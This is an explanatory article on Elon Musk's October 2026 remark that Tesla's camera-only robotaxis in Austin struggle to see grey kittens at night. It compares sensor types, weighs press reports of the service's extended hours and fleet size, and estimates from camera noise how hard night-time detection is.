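# Tesla's robotaxis and small animals at night: Elon Musk's October 2026 statement and the dispute over camera-only driving

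## How a driverless taxi sees the road

Late on Friday 2 October 2026, Tesla extended the hours of its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the main problem the company still had to solve was how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*.

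A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car with no human driver. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the rider enters a destination in an app, checks the fare and waiting time, and confirms. When the car arrives, everyone buckles up and the rider touches "Start Ride" on a screen. After that, nobody in the car can steer or brake. To stop early, the rider can ask the car to pull over or press a stop button on the ceiling. A Tesla support agent may then speak through the cabin's loudspeakers.

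Tesla runs the service with a version of the Model Y, the crossover it also sells to private customers, and the Cybercab, a gold two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The Cybercab opened to the public in Austin on 4 September 2026, as Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab Roundup*.

### Supervised and unsupervised driving

Tesla also sells driver-assistance software to owners of its cars, under the name FSD (Supervised). FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, and Tesla added "Supervised" in early 2024 (Miller, *Seeing Like a Sedan*). The software steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over. It is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation published by the engineering association SAE International. The driver stays liable for what the car does (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably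 see pets at night*).

The cars in the Austin service are at Level 4. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a document for police and fire crews, describes the Robotaxi as designed to perform the entire driving task without input from a human driver. The first Austin cars, in June 2025, carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and Tesla later began to remove the monitors, according to InsideEVs. A Tesla that drives with neither a driver nor a monitor on board is called "unsupervised". Tesla staff can still move a stopped Robotaxi remotely to clear the road after something has gone wrong, but this doesn't help in the second before a collision.

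If the software in a supervised car misses a cat at night, the driver may still see it and brake. An unsupervised car has no such backup. A good record in customers' cars is therefore weak evidence of how the software would do alone, because attentive drivers prevent some of the collisions that would have exposed its misses.

### From the sensor to the brakes

If a cat walks out from between two parked cars, a driverless car must complete five steps to stop in time. First, its sensors must record some trace of the animal. The software must then pick the cat out of those readings as an object separate from the road and work out where it is. Third, it must predict where the cat will be over the next few seconds. Fourth, it uses that prediction to choose whether to carry on, slow down, swerve or brake hard. Finally, the brakes must stop the car.

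The car keeps moving during each step. If the first four steps take time *t* and the car, travelling at speed *v*, then brakes with deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13.4 metres every second. If the first four steps take half a second and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on dry asphalt, it needs roughly 6.7 metres plus 12.8 metres, or about 20 metres in all. At 40 miles per hour, it needs nearly 32 metres. If the software first detects the cat at 10 metres, a car going 30 miles per hour will still be moving when it reaches the cat, even if it brakes hard.

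Companies build this chain in different ways. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses separate neural networks for perception and planning, so after a mistake its engineers can find out whether the error was in interpreting the scene or in choosing what to do. Tesla trains a single network end to end to turn camera images into driving commands. Miller argues that this makes a failure hard to diagnose. In the case of the cat, an outsider who knows only that the car did not brake cannot tell whether the software missed the animal or detected something small and did not treat it as a reason to stop. Musk's phrase "hard to see" implies that the problem is in sensing and detection, at the start of the chain.

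### Passive and active sensors

A camera is a passive sensor, which means it emits nothing and only records the light that reaches its lens. That light comes from the sun, or at night from street lamps and the car's own headlights, and reflects off objects into the camera. An object is hard to detect in the image unless it stands out from its background. This is usually measured as contrast, the difference in brightness between the object and its background divided by the background's brightness. A white dog on black asphalt has high contrast, while an animal that reflects as much light as the road has almost none, even at noon, though by day its colour and the shadow under it may make it visible.

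A camera cannot supply the light it needs to see in the dark. Headlights help, but Miller notes that they work best on things built to reflect light, such as road signs, lane markings and the tail lights of other cars. Road debris and pedestrians in dark clothes are harder to see. A low sun or oncoming headlights can also blind a camera for a moment. According to Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Tesla's vehicle manuals warn that dim roads can degrade the cameras' images.

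Cameras do not measure distance directly, so Tesla's software estimates it in two ways. It compares images from cameras with overlapping views, as a brain does with two eyes, and it compares successive images from one camera as the car moves. Both methods depend on finding the same point in two images, which is easy for the corner of a truck but much harder for a dim patch on a dim road. However, cameras can detect things that other sensors detect poorly or not at all, such as the colour of a traffic light and the words on a sign.

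Lidar is an active sensor, which means it supplies its own signal. It sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres out and back, and the object is 30 metres away. Many thousands of these measurements form a three-dimensional outline of whatever is on the road. Lidar does not need street lighting, and it can distinguish a cat from asphalt of the same brightness because the cat sticks up from the ground. However, rain, snow and fog can block or scatter the pulses, and an object that reflects very little of the laser's light is harder to detect at long range.

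Radar works on the same principle with radio waves. It measures distance from the timing of the echo, and speed from the change in the echo's frequency. Radio waves pass through fog and dust that stop light, but an ordinary car radar gives a much coarser picture than lidar and responds most strongly to metal. Miller gives an example from a 2005 desert race for driverless cars. The winner, Stanford University's "Stanley", carried cameras, laser scanners and radar. When dust from a vehicle ahead obscured the cameras and lasers, the radar could still detect metal obstacles. Stanley's builders merged all these readings into a single model of the terrain, a method called sensor fusion that became standard in the industry.

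Ultrasonic sensors, the small discs in many car bumpers, are active too. They send out pulses of sound and work over a few metres, which is enough for parking.

### The sensors Tesla has used and dropped

Tesla once fitted three of these four kinds of sensor. In 2016 it began equipping all its cars with hardware intended for eventual self-driving. This included eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a forward-facing radar, according to a passage from Tesla's website quoted at the time by IPVM, a publication on video surveillance. Tesla presented the radar as a safeguard that provided data on a "redundant wavelength" and could detect objects through heavy rain, fog, dust and even the car ahead.

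Tesla changed its mind five years later. It removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022, according to its support page. Version 9 of its FSD software, also released in 2021, ignored radar and relied on the cameras alone, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. Tesla reasoned that roads are built for people, who drive by sight, and that radar readings would only pollute the camera data, according to Electrek (2022). Tesla limited automatic steering in cars without radar to 75 miles per hour until May 2022.

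Tesla next removed the ultrasonic sensors. From October 2022 it built the Model 3 and Model Y without them for North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan, and it planned to do the same with the Model S and Model X in 2023, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022). Their removal has little bearing on whether a car can avoid a cat on a dark street, because they have a range of only a few metres and the car needs 20 metres to stop. Tesla has not put lidar in any production car.

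Contrary to this history, Miller writes that Tesla quietly brought radar back in late 2023 with its fourth generation of self-driving hardware. Tesla's own pages do not support this. *About Self-Driving*, a chapter of the owner's manual for Tesla's Cybertruck pickup, says that the self-driving features use the cameras on the front, rear and sides, and does not mention radar. Even if some cars were built with a radar unit, that would not show that the driving software uses it. Miller also describes the Cybercab as having no lidar or radar.

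Among the cars now in service, the Robotaxi version of the Model Y uses a "camera suite" and sound detection to notice the lights and sirens of emergency vehicles, according to Tesla's guidance for first responders. It also has one more camera than the ordinary Model Y, in the front grille. The Cybercab has eight exterior cameras: two on the windshield, one on each front fender, one in each door pillar, one on the front bumper and one at the rear. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) confirms the ones on the fenders and pillars. CleanTechnica's *10 Facts About The Tesla Cybercab* (2026) states that cameras are the car's only sensors, with no radar or lidar. That is true of the sensors it uses to see the road, but Alvarez reports that a small radar above the seats measures the passengers so that the airbags inflate correctly.

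### Operating conditions

Every driverless-car company limits the places, hours and weather in which its cars may run. The industry calls these limits the "operational design domain". Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, defines its own partly by geographic boundaries and types of road, and Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* has a page on light and weather. A company can therefore deal with a weakness either by fixing it or by keeping the cars off the road in conditions where it would matter.

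In version 1.3 of its plan for first responders, from April 2026, Tesla includes all public roads, freeways among them, in the Robotaxi's domain, at "all times of day and night" and in light and moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength winds. The actual service has been more limited. In September 2026, a 10-minute Cybercab trip in Austin took 70 minutes because the car could not use highways, according to *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026). The plan refers readers to Tesla's website for opening hours, which in early September were 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in all six cities then served.

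Because of this gap, a closing time is useful evidence. Texas does not close the gap with its own test; companies there attest that their vehicles meet the state's requirements, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). A company may also close at night because demand is low or the cars need charging and cleaning. But an idle robotaxi earns nothing, so Tesla has a reason to stay open, and its staff have linked the hours to the software. In early September, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told a customer who wanted a late-night ride that round-the-clock service would come in about a month, once the company had integrated the next piece of technology planned for version 15, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (2026).

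According to 凤凰网, Tesla said that by July 2026 its fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles without a major incident caused by the car. Because the fleet parks for the night, probably few of those miles were driven in the small hours, so the total is little evidence of how safely the cars drive at 3 a.m.

Closing early reduces the number of miles the fleet drives in the dark, and so the number of animals it is likely to meet, but it doesn't protect the animals that cars still meet at night. The sun sets in Austin at about 7:15 p.m. in early October, so a car that works until 10 p.m. drives in the dark for well over two hours, and one that starts at 6 a.m. sets out before dawn. *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (Rockweew, 2026) reports that Tesla had moved its closing time to 1 a.m. by 23 October. A later closing time could mean that the software had got better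 at finding animals, or only that Tesla had decided to accept more of the risk.

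## Musk's statement and the hours of the Austin service

Tesla's Robotaxi account posted the new closing time on X late on Friday evening, 2 October. It said the Austin service was "now available until 11pm". Musk reposted the notice and gave the old and new hours. He then wrote that "the main thing we're trying to solve" was how to avoid running over pets when they are hard to see at night. According to Lambert, he added that Tesla was "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

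Press reports differ on the date because of time zones. Popa gives Friday, Potter gives 3 October, and *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Saturday local time. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID number, and Musk's corresponds to 11:27 p.m. on Friday in Austin, when it was already Saturday in New York.

Musk mentioned the new hours and the unsolved problem together, but he did not say outright that the service closes at night because of pets. Readers could naturally infer this, since he was commenting on a notice about hours. However, "the main thing" implies that there are other things, which he did not name.

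Musk also did not say how often the cars miss a grey kitten, from what distance they usually detect one, or how good they must become before Tesla runs them all night. An engineer might be "trying to solve" the problem whether a car misses one kitten in ten or one in a thousand, but those rates would justify very different closing times. Musk mentioned no particular collision, set no date for a fix, and did not compare the cars with human drivers, who would also struggle to see such a kitten. When a user replied to the post, he answered that ordinary cameras can see very well in the dark if the AI does the "photon count", meaning it works from the camera's raw light readings.

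### What the headlines added

Most of the coverage overstated Musk's statement. According to Lambert's headline, Musk had explained why the Robotaxi "is not running at night", and according to Potter's, grey kittens were "grounding" the cars. But the cars had been driving after dark every evening, in the conditions Musk described.

Popa's headline attributes to Musk the view that the cars "still cannot reliably see pets at night". That may be true, but Musk did not say it, and his statement does not imply it, since a company can work hard on a failure that is already rare. The summary under the headline describes the cars as "still working on spotting animals that blend into the road", which is closer to his words.

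The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, went furthest, presenting Musk's remark about pets as his own admission of a general problem with night driving. But in the article, Tangermann doubts that Musk was being honest about his reasons and suggests the remark may have been an excuse.

Other outlets narrowed the subject from pets to cats. In *האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק*, published in the Israeli business daily Globes, ריזמן (2026) called cats the surprising challenge facing Musk's taxi. Three weeks later the Spanish news site Qué! reported that the grey cats had become a meme. The focus on cats leaves out part of the problem, because Musk's kitten was an example of something small and low in contrast. A dark dog or a piece of black tyre differs in size but has the same low contrast. Musk made no claim about people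 in dark clothes, so his remark is not evidence of whether the cars detect them.

Qué!'s *Robotaxi Tesla gatos* (2026) also reports that Musk confirmed Tesla trains its AI to detect grey cats at night. His October post does not mention training. Tesla probably does train on such cases, but another way to avoid hitting a kitten is to drive more slowly after dark. Under the earlier stopping-distance assumptions, a car travelling at 20 miles per hour needs about 10 metres to stop, half the distance it needs at 30, so it can detect the animal much later and still stop in time.

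### Closing times since the launch

When Tesla opened the service in June 2025, the app took ride requests from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to Lambert. By late August 2026, the hours were 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to *Tesla rüstet Robotaxi-Flotte vor Cybercab-Start auf* (Schock, 2026). Several outlets reported both the 10 p.m. closing time and the move to 11 p.m., which Tesla's own account announced.

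The evidence for the later closing times is weaker. On 17 October, Rockweew (2026) reported in *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin*, on the Brazilian site TecStudio, that closing had moved to midnight. The Chinese news service DoNews reported the same change a day later in *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi运营延至午夜* (2026), an item labelled as AI-generated. Both put the fleet at about 300 cars, which suggests that they drew on the same original and shouldn't count as independent sources. Rockweew is also the source for the 1 a.m. closing on 23 October.

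The only source for the 2 a.m. closing time is *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车美国7城运营至凌晨2点* (奇闻风向标, 2026), a post of 1 November by an account on the Chinese portal Sina. It reads like an advertisement, with a question about staying out late on a weekend night and the offer of a ride home in a Tesla with dimmed screens and soft cabin lights. The title implies that the service ran until 2 a.m. in all seven US cities it then covered, but the text is vaguer and could refer to only some of them.

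Although none of these late-October reports would be enough alone, they are more convincing together because each gives a closing time one hour later than the last, and the extension Tesla itself announced was also one hour.

| Date | Reported closing time | Time from sunset to closing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | midnight | about 3 h 25 min | Lambert |
| Late August 2026 | 10 p.m. | about 2 h | Schock |
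| 2 October 2026 | 11 p.m. | about 3 h 45 min | Lambert |
| About 17 October 2026 | midnight | about 5 h | Rockweew; DoNews |
| About 23 October 2026 | 1 a.m. | about 6 h | Rockweew |
| By 1 November 2026 | 2 a.m. | about 8 h 15 min | 奇闻风向标 |

The third column follows from the sun's position over Austin. Between late August and 1 November, the evening period of driving in the dark grew about fourfold, partly because the season changed. The sun set more than two hours earlier by 1 November, partly because US clocks went back that morning. If Tesla had kept the 10 p.m. closing, its cars would still have spent over four hours in the dark each evening, twice as long as in August.

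Lambert and Popa both point out that the service closed earlier in October 2026 than on its first day. It ran for 17 hours a day instead of 18, but more of those hours were in the dark. In June the sun sets in Austin after 8:30 p.m. and rises at about 6:30 a.m., so a car on the original timetable drove in the dark for just under four hours. In early October, when the service closed at 11 p.m., a car drove in the dark for about five hours, including an hour and a half before sunrise. The first cars also carried safety monitors. The October service therefore relied more on the software than the launch service did.

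### Whether 10 p.m. was a cut

Potter writes that Tesla "trimmed" the hours to a 10 p.m. cutoff across its markets, but gives no reason. Schock describes the same hours as an extension, and writes that Tesla made it while improving the software that predicts demand and sends cars to riders, without changing the driving software. Schock and DoNews both report that the hours had been growing in stages since August.

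They may be comparing 10 p.m. with different closing times. The service that closed at midnight in June 2025 was small and invitation-only, with a monitor in every car. Around June 2026, Tesla launched unsupervised cars across the Austin metropolitan area, as RTTNews' *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin* reported. Schock refers specifically to the hours of the driverless service. If the unsupervised cars initially stopped before 10 p.m., then the 10 p.m. closing extended their hours but was still earlier than the midnight closing of June 2025.

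This would fit with a cautious operator, which would take the human out of the car, shorten its night hours, and then lengthen them again. But that is only a possible reading. According to Schock's page, AI helped to write it, and Potter's version is simpler.

### Elluswamy's forecast and version 15

In early September, Elluswamy forecast round-the-clock service in about a month, with the help of version 15. The Emirati newspaper البيان reported on 7 September that the service "may" run around the clock, but its headline, *«تسلا» تشغّل «روبوتاكسي» على مدار الساعة في أكتوبر* (2026), presented round-the-clock service in October as definite.

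Going by the reported hours, Elluswamy's forecast did not come true on time, although Tesla did extend the service as he expected. When he made the forecast, the service was closed for eight hours a night. About a month later, Tesla had opened one of those hours. By 1 November it had opened four, if the 2 a.m. report is right, and the service was still closed from 2 to 6 a.m.

The coverage presents version 15, the next major release of Tesla's driving software, as the fix for night driving, though Musk did not mention it in his post. DoNews reported on 18 October that Tesla was about to release version 15, with a new network of 10 billion parameters that Tesla meant to solve difficulties such as recognition at night. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training. A network with more of them can learn finer distinctions, such as the one between a curled-up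 animal and a patch of repaired asphalt.

A larger network would not necessarily detect small animals better at night, even if the machine-written figure is correct, because it cannot recover light that never reached the camera. It must also do more calculations on the computer already in the car, and any delay lengthens the stopping distance. Whether version 15 helps detect kittens depends on how much usable light the cameras already collect and how much of it the older software fails to use.

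### How many cars, and where

The number of animals a fleet encounters at night depends on its operating hours and how many of its cars are on the road. Published counts of Tesla's cars differ widely.

Popa's outlet, The Next Web, tracked the Austin cars in August 2026 and found that they were running without safety monitors and that the fleet had shrunk to about 17. Smith (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Is Now Taking Paying Customers In Austin*, reports that Tesla had permission to operate 45 Cybercabs commercially in the city when the model opened to paying customers in early September. Riders could not request a Cybercab; the app assigned either a Cybercab or a Model Y based on group size and availability. On 3 October Lambert judged that the service had "barely scaled" since its launch, even with the Cybercabs. The reports of 300 cars appeared two weeks later.

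Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that counts Tesla's cars, listed 34 driverless Model Ys in Houston in late October.

| Date in 2026 | Number of cars | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | about 17 | Austin fleet, as tracked by an outlet | Popa |
| Early September | 45 | Cybercabs Tesla may run commercially in Austin | Smith |
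| 17–18 October | 300 or more | Tesla's fleet, on an unclear basis | Rockweew; DoNews |
| 18 October | about 1,000 | Cars in a federal inquiry into speeding near schools | DoNews |
| 26 October | 34 | Driverless Model Ys in Houston | Lambert |

These figures count different things, so they don't show growth from 17 to 1,000 in ten weeks. An outside tracker can miss cars that are parked or in repair. A permit sets a maximum, and the operator may run fewer cars. A count of registered cars can include ones that have never carried a passenger, and a national total can include supervised cars in California. Rockweew links the figure of 300 to the Cybercab and Austin, while DoNews gives it for the Robotaxi fleet. If all 300 were Cybercabs carrying passengers in Austin, Tesla must have received permission for many more than the 45 it was allowed six weeks earlier. More likely, the figure covers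 more than one city or model, or includes cars not yet in service.

In early September, Tesla's robotaxi app offered rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. By 19 November Tesla had added Fort Worth and San Antonio, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. All eight cities are in Texas or Florida, where regulation is lighter. Tesla also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a driver supervising every car, as California requires. The Cybercab itself runs only in Austin and Dallas.

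A larger service area does not always mean much more service. When Tesla entered Houston in April, it covered about 25 square miles in the north-west of the metropolitan area. On 26 October it published a new, rocket-shaped map that reached downtown and the suburb of Bellaire. *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (Lambert, 2026) reports that two days later the creator of Robotaxi Tracker pointed out that the map included downtown places where the cars would not go, and that the app had quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip. Longer hours, likewise, do not always mean much more night driving. A service that is open until 2 a.m. with a handful of cars drives far fewer miles in the dark than Waymo, which runs roughly 4,000 cars around the clock.

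### Why the hours grew so quickly

If the late-October reports are right, Tesla moved its closing time from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. in 30 days, just after Musk described an unsolved problem with night driving. The change could reflect better software, a greater willingness to accept risk, or reasons unrelated to animals.

The number of hard-to-see animals the fleet hits each night is the number of cars, times the hours each car drives in the dark, times the number of such animals it meets in its path per hour, times the fraction of those it hits. Between early October, when the service closed at 10 p.m., and early November, when it closed at 2 a.m., the hours of darkness before closing tripled from about 2¾ to 8¼. With the same number of cars and the same rate of encounters, Tesla would have had to improve its software enough to cut the fraction hit by two thirds to keep the number of animals hit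 from rising. If it also added cars, it would have had to cut the fraction further.

This estimate uses invented but reasonable numbers: 50 cars, each meeting one such animal per 1,000 hours of night driving and hitting one in ten of those it meets. Together, the cars would hit an animal every 73 nights on the 10 p.m. timetable and every 24 nights on the 2 a.m. timetable. On either timetable, collisions would be too rare for a rider to notice.

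These encounters are also too rare for Tesla to learn much from them in a few weeks. In the 15 days between the move to 11 p.m. and the reported move to midnight, those 50 cars would have met about three hard-to-see animals. Even 300 cars would have met only 18. That is too few to tell whether the software hits one animal in ten or one in thirty, because the first rate would produce about two collisions and the second fewer than one. If Tesla did extend the hours because the software had improved, its evidence must have come from simulation, staged tests, or video from the far larger number of customers' cars. Such video could show how early the software detects an animal, whether the software or the driver then brakes.

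Elluswamy's statement supports the software explanation because it tied longer hours to new technology before the hours grew. DoNews went further and named version 15 as the main reason for the midnight closing. That is hard to accept because DoNews also describes version 15 as still to come. It could have made the cars safer the night before only if the Robotaxi fleet received it ahead of customers.

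The argument that Tesla accepted the risk starts with the tense of Musk's statement. Tesla was still "trying to solve" the problem on the evening it added an hour of night driving, so it had decided to drive more in the dark before solving it. Potter concluded that the extra hour appeared to be the limit of what Tesla was willing to risk, though if so, that limit lasted about two weeks.

Tangermann points out that by 10 p.m. in October the sun has been down for almost three hours and that it gets no darker by 11, and takes this as a reason to doubt Musk's sincerity. A more charitable reading is that a company whose cars already drive at 9:30 p.m. has accepted the risk of meeting a grey kitten in the dark, and a later closing time adds more miles at the same risk. Even so, the timetable was an odd way to protect cats, since they tend to be most active around dusk and dawn and the cars were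 on the road at both times.

Several facts suggest that the service closed at 10 p.m. for reasons unrelated to animals. According to Schock, Tesla's Bay Area service closed at the same hour. A human driver watches the road there, so the fear that an unsupervised car will miss a kitten cannot explain that closing time. Tesla may instead have wanted a single timetable for all its cities, or wanted its support staff to finish work at the same time.

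Charging is another possible reason for the limited hours. A fleet that closes from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. has eight hours to charge and clean every car, but only four if it closes at 2 a.m. To stay open all night, Tesla must take cars out of service in turn, which is much easier with 300 cars than with 17. Fleet growth could therefore explain the longer hours even if what the cameras can see did not change.

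Demand may explain the timing of at least one change in hours. When Tesla moved closing to 1 a.m., it also added the Circuit of the Americas racetrack to the Austin service area, in time for that weekend's Formula 1 Grand Prix, according to Rockweew. Thousands of visitors would want rides late at night. The 2 a.m. closing is also consistent with late-night demand, since bars in Austin can serve until 2 a.m. and the Sina post was aimed at people on a night out.

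However, Musk volunteered the animal explanation, and he had little reason to bring up dead kittens when he could have just mentioned a shortage of chargers. But a car being careful about kittens does make a more appealing story than a fleet too small to run all night.

The sequence looks like a mixture of these explanations. The race accounts well for the 1 a.m. step. Musk's words show that Tesla took the 11 p.m. step before it had solved the problem. Better software may have contributed to any of the steps, but neither Musk nor Elluswamy offered a measurement that would show it. On 2 October Tesla extended the hours only in Austin, which is another reason to doubt that software alone set them, since a grey kitten is just as hard to see in Dallas. Tesla may sensibly have wanted to try the later closing in one city first, but that is a decision about how much risk to take and where.

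## Why a grey kitten on a grey road is hard for a camera

Musk gave no figures for his grey kitten, but a rough calculation shows which part of the task is hard. Suppose a Tesla is driving down an Austin street at 35 miles per hour, and a kitten 15 centimetres tall is standing in its lane. This is an illustration, not a test of a Robotaxi, and all the numbers used except the camera's pixel count are reasonable assumptions.

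### Distance and size

At 35 miles per hour, the car covers 15.6 metres every second. With the same half-second response and hard braking as before, it needs about 25 metres to stop, so the software must detect the kitten from at least that far away.

At that distance the kitten spans 0.34 degrees, about two thirds of the width of a full moon. According to Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, the company's newer cameras use a 5-megapixel Sony sensor, the IMX963, up from 1.2 megapixels in the previous hardware. A 5-megapixel picture of ordinary proportions is up to about 2,900 pixels wide. If those pixels cover a 50-degree view of the road ahead, each degree gets 58 pixels, and the kitten is about 20 pixels tall. On the older sensor it would be about 9 pixels tall.

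By day, twenty pixels is enough to show a body, a head and a tail, and a person would probably recognise a cat. Resolution is therefore not the main limit for the newer cameras, at least for the one that points straight ahead. A wide-angle camera that spread the same pixels over 120 degrees would show a kitten only 8 pixels tall.

### Contrast and noise

Telling the kitten's pixels from the road's is harder. When a pixel absorbs a photon, a separate packet of light, it usually frees one electron, and at the end of the exposure the sensor measures how many electrons each pixel has collected. If a pixel of road collects *N* electrons on average and the kitten's contrast with the road is *C*, then the average for a pixel of kitten differs by *C·N* electrons. A contrast of 0.05 means the kitten is 5 percent darker or lighter than the asphalt.

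Two kinds of random error obscure this difference. Photons arrive irregularly, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average might collect 90 in one picture and 110 in the next. This variation is typically √*N* electrons. The sensor's electronics add a second error, called read noise, each time they measure a pixel, typically *s* electrons. The two errors are independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and one pixel's total noise is √(*N* + *s*²).

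A kitten covers many pixels, however, and the software can pool them. Over *n* pixels the difference adds up *n* times, but the random errors partly cancel and grow only by √*n*. The signal-to-noise ratio for the whole animal is therefore:

SNR = *C·N*·√*n* / √(*N* + *s*²)

Suppose a kitten fills a square of 20 by 20 pixels, so *n* is 400, with a contrast of 0.05 and a read noise of 3 electrons. If the road gives each pixel 10 electrons, the kitten differs from it by half an electron per pixel, against noise of 4.4, which is too little to detect from any single pixel. Combining all 400 pixels gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.3. With ten times as much light, or 100 electrons per pixel, the ratio is 9.6.

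Simple software could reliably detect a darker kitten at a ratio of 9.6, but not at 2.3. Such software might check 1,000 kitten-sized patches of road in each picture, 30 pictures a second, and flag any patch that is darker than the road by more than six times the noise. At a ratio of 9.6, it would flag the kitten almost every time, and random noise would cause a false flag about once in nine hours. At 2.3, it would miss almost every kitten. To catch nine in ten from a single picture, it would have to flag any patch darker than the road by more than about one times the noise, and it would then flag about 150 empty patches in every picture.

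It can do better by combining pictures, since noise also averages out over time. Getting from 2.3 to 9.6 takes about 17 pictures, or a little under 0.6 seconds. The car moves 9 metres in that time, more than a third of its stopping distance. The software must also keep the pictures aligned on the kitten while the car, and perhaps the kitten, is moving.

Contrast matters even more than light. On the darker road, a kitten with a contrast of 0.2 would have a ratio of 9.2, nearly as high as ten times the light would give. This is why Musk gave the colour of both the animal and the tarmac in his example. A camera might easily detect a ginger kitten on the same street.

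### Street lamps and headlights

The number of electrons a pixel collects depends on how well the street is lit. Suppose a weak lamp on a side street puts 5 lux on the asphalt (lux is the usual unit for the light falling on a surface) and the asphalt reflects a tenth of it. With an f/2 lens, pixels 3 micrometres across and an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, about 35 photons reach each pixel. Losses in the colour filter and the sensor reduce these to roughly 10 electrons. A brightly lit junction, at 50 lux, would give about 100 electrons, and a robotaxi can meet both conditions in one short trip. With only a full moon for light, the pixel would collect less than one electron.

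Headlights usually increase the contrast between a grey kitten and a grey road. The beam from a lamp 65 centimetres above the ground meets the road 25 metres ahead at an angle of only 1.5 degrees, so most of the light continues away from the car. The beam hits the kitten's upright side almost squarely, so more light reflects back. In headlights alone, the kitten therefore tends to look brighter than the road around it. Its eyes also shine if it looks towards the car.

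Street lamps often have the opposite effect. They light the road and the kitten's back from above but leave the side facing the car in shade, so the kitten appears as a dark shape on a lighter road. When both kinds of light fall on the same spot, their effects can partly cancel. Adding light can therefore make an animal harder to see if it brightens a dark silhouette until it matches the road. A contrast of 0.05 is a hard case of this kind. Most cats on most streets won't have contrast this low, but a fleet that drives every night will eventually encounter one that does.

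A street lamp lights the kitten equally well wherever the car is, but light from the headlights falls with the square of the distance, so at 50 metres the kitten gets a quarter of the light it gets at 25. The kitten also covers a quarter as many pixels. If the contrast stays the same and each pixel collects 100 electrons at 25 metres, the ratio at 50 metres is 4.8 under steady street lighting and 2.1 under headlights. The software therefore gets much less warning on an unlit road, which matters more as the car goes faster.

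### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the road is a perfectly even grey, but real asphalt has patches, tar seams, oil stains, manhole covers and wet leaves. More light does not average these away, because they are actually darker or lighter than their surroundings. If kitten-sized areas of a road typically differ from one another by 3 percent, a kitten that differs by 5 percent cannot stand out by more than about 1.7 times that variation, even at noon.

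By day, people and software use shape, colour and movement to tell a cat, which has ears and legs, from an oil stain. But these details are smaller than the whole animal, so they vanish first as the light fails. A kitten's ear, 3 centimetres tall, covers about 4 by 4 pixels at 25 metres. Its ratio is less than 0.5 on the dim street and only 1.9 on the bright one. At some light levels, the sensor can therefore detect something on the road without recording enough detail to show what it is.

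A camera can also confuse a kitten with a shadow. A street lamp behind a tree casts dark patches about the size of a kitten, and they move when the wind blows.

Movement helps the software notice an animal but blurs its image. A kitten running across the road at 3 metres per second, 25 metres from the camera, moves 13 pixels, or about two thirds of its own height, during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but collects less light. By day, there is enough light for a short exposure.

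Glare makes the kitten harder to detect by adding stray light to the image. If light from oncoming headlights scatters inside the lens and adds 100 electrons to every pixel showing the dim street, the kitten still differs from the road by half an electron, but the noise rises from 4.4 electrons to nearly 11. The ratio falls from 2.3 to 0.9.

An animal may also be crouching or hidden from view. A kitten that crouches to 8 centimetres is about 11 pixels tall, and its ratio on the dim street falls to 1.7. If a kitten steps out from behind a parked car 15 metres ahead, braking alone cannot save it at 35 miles per hour, whatever sensors the car has. Crouching can occasionally help a kitten, because the Cybercab has a ground clearance of 144 millimetres, according to Tesla. The car could pass over an animal that stayed low and still between its wheels, but its underside would touch one 15 centimetres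 tall.

### Few night pictures, and no cats

Software learns to recognise animals from examples, and public collections of driving pictures contain relatively few taken at night. About 20 percent of the 100,000 video clips in BDD100K, a widely used collection, were filmed at night, according to *WTEFNet* (2025), a paper on low-light detection for driver assistance. *WTEFNet* adds a set of dark road scenes from Shanghai, with labels for pedestrians, cars, trucks, buses, bicycles, traffic lights and traffic signs, but none for animals.

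Night pictures are also expensive to label, because the people who draw boxes around the objects have trouble seeing them. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of road datasets, gives this cost as a reason some researchers use simulated scenes or artificially darkened daytime pictures. A darkened picture is only as realistic as its model of noise, and noise matters most when the camera has to detect a grey kitten on a grey road.

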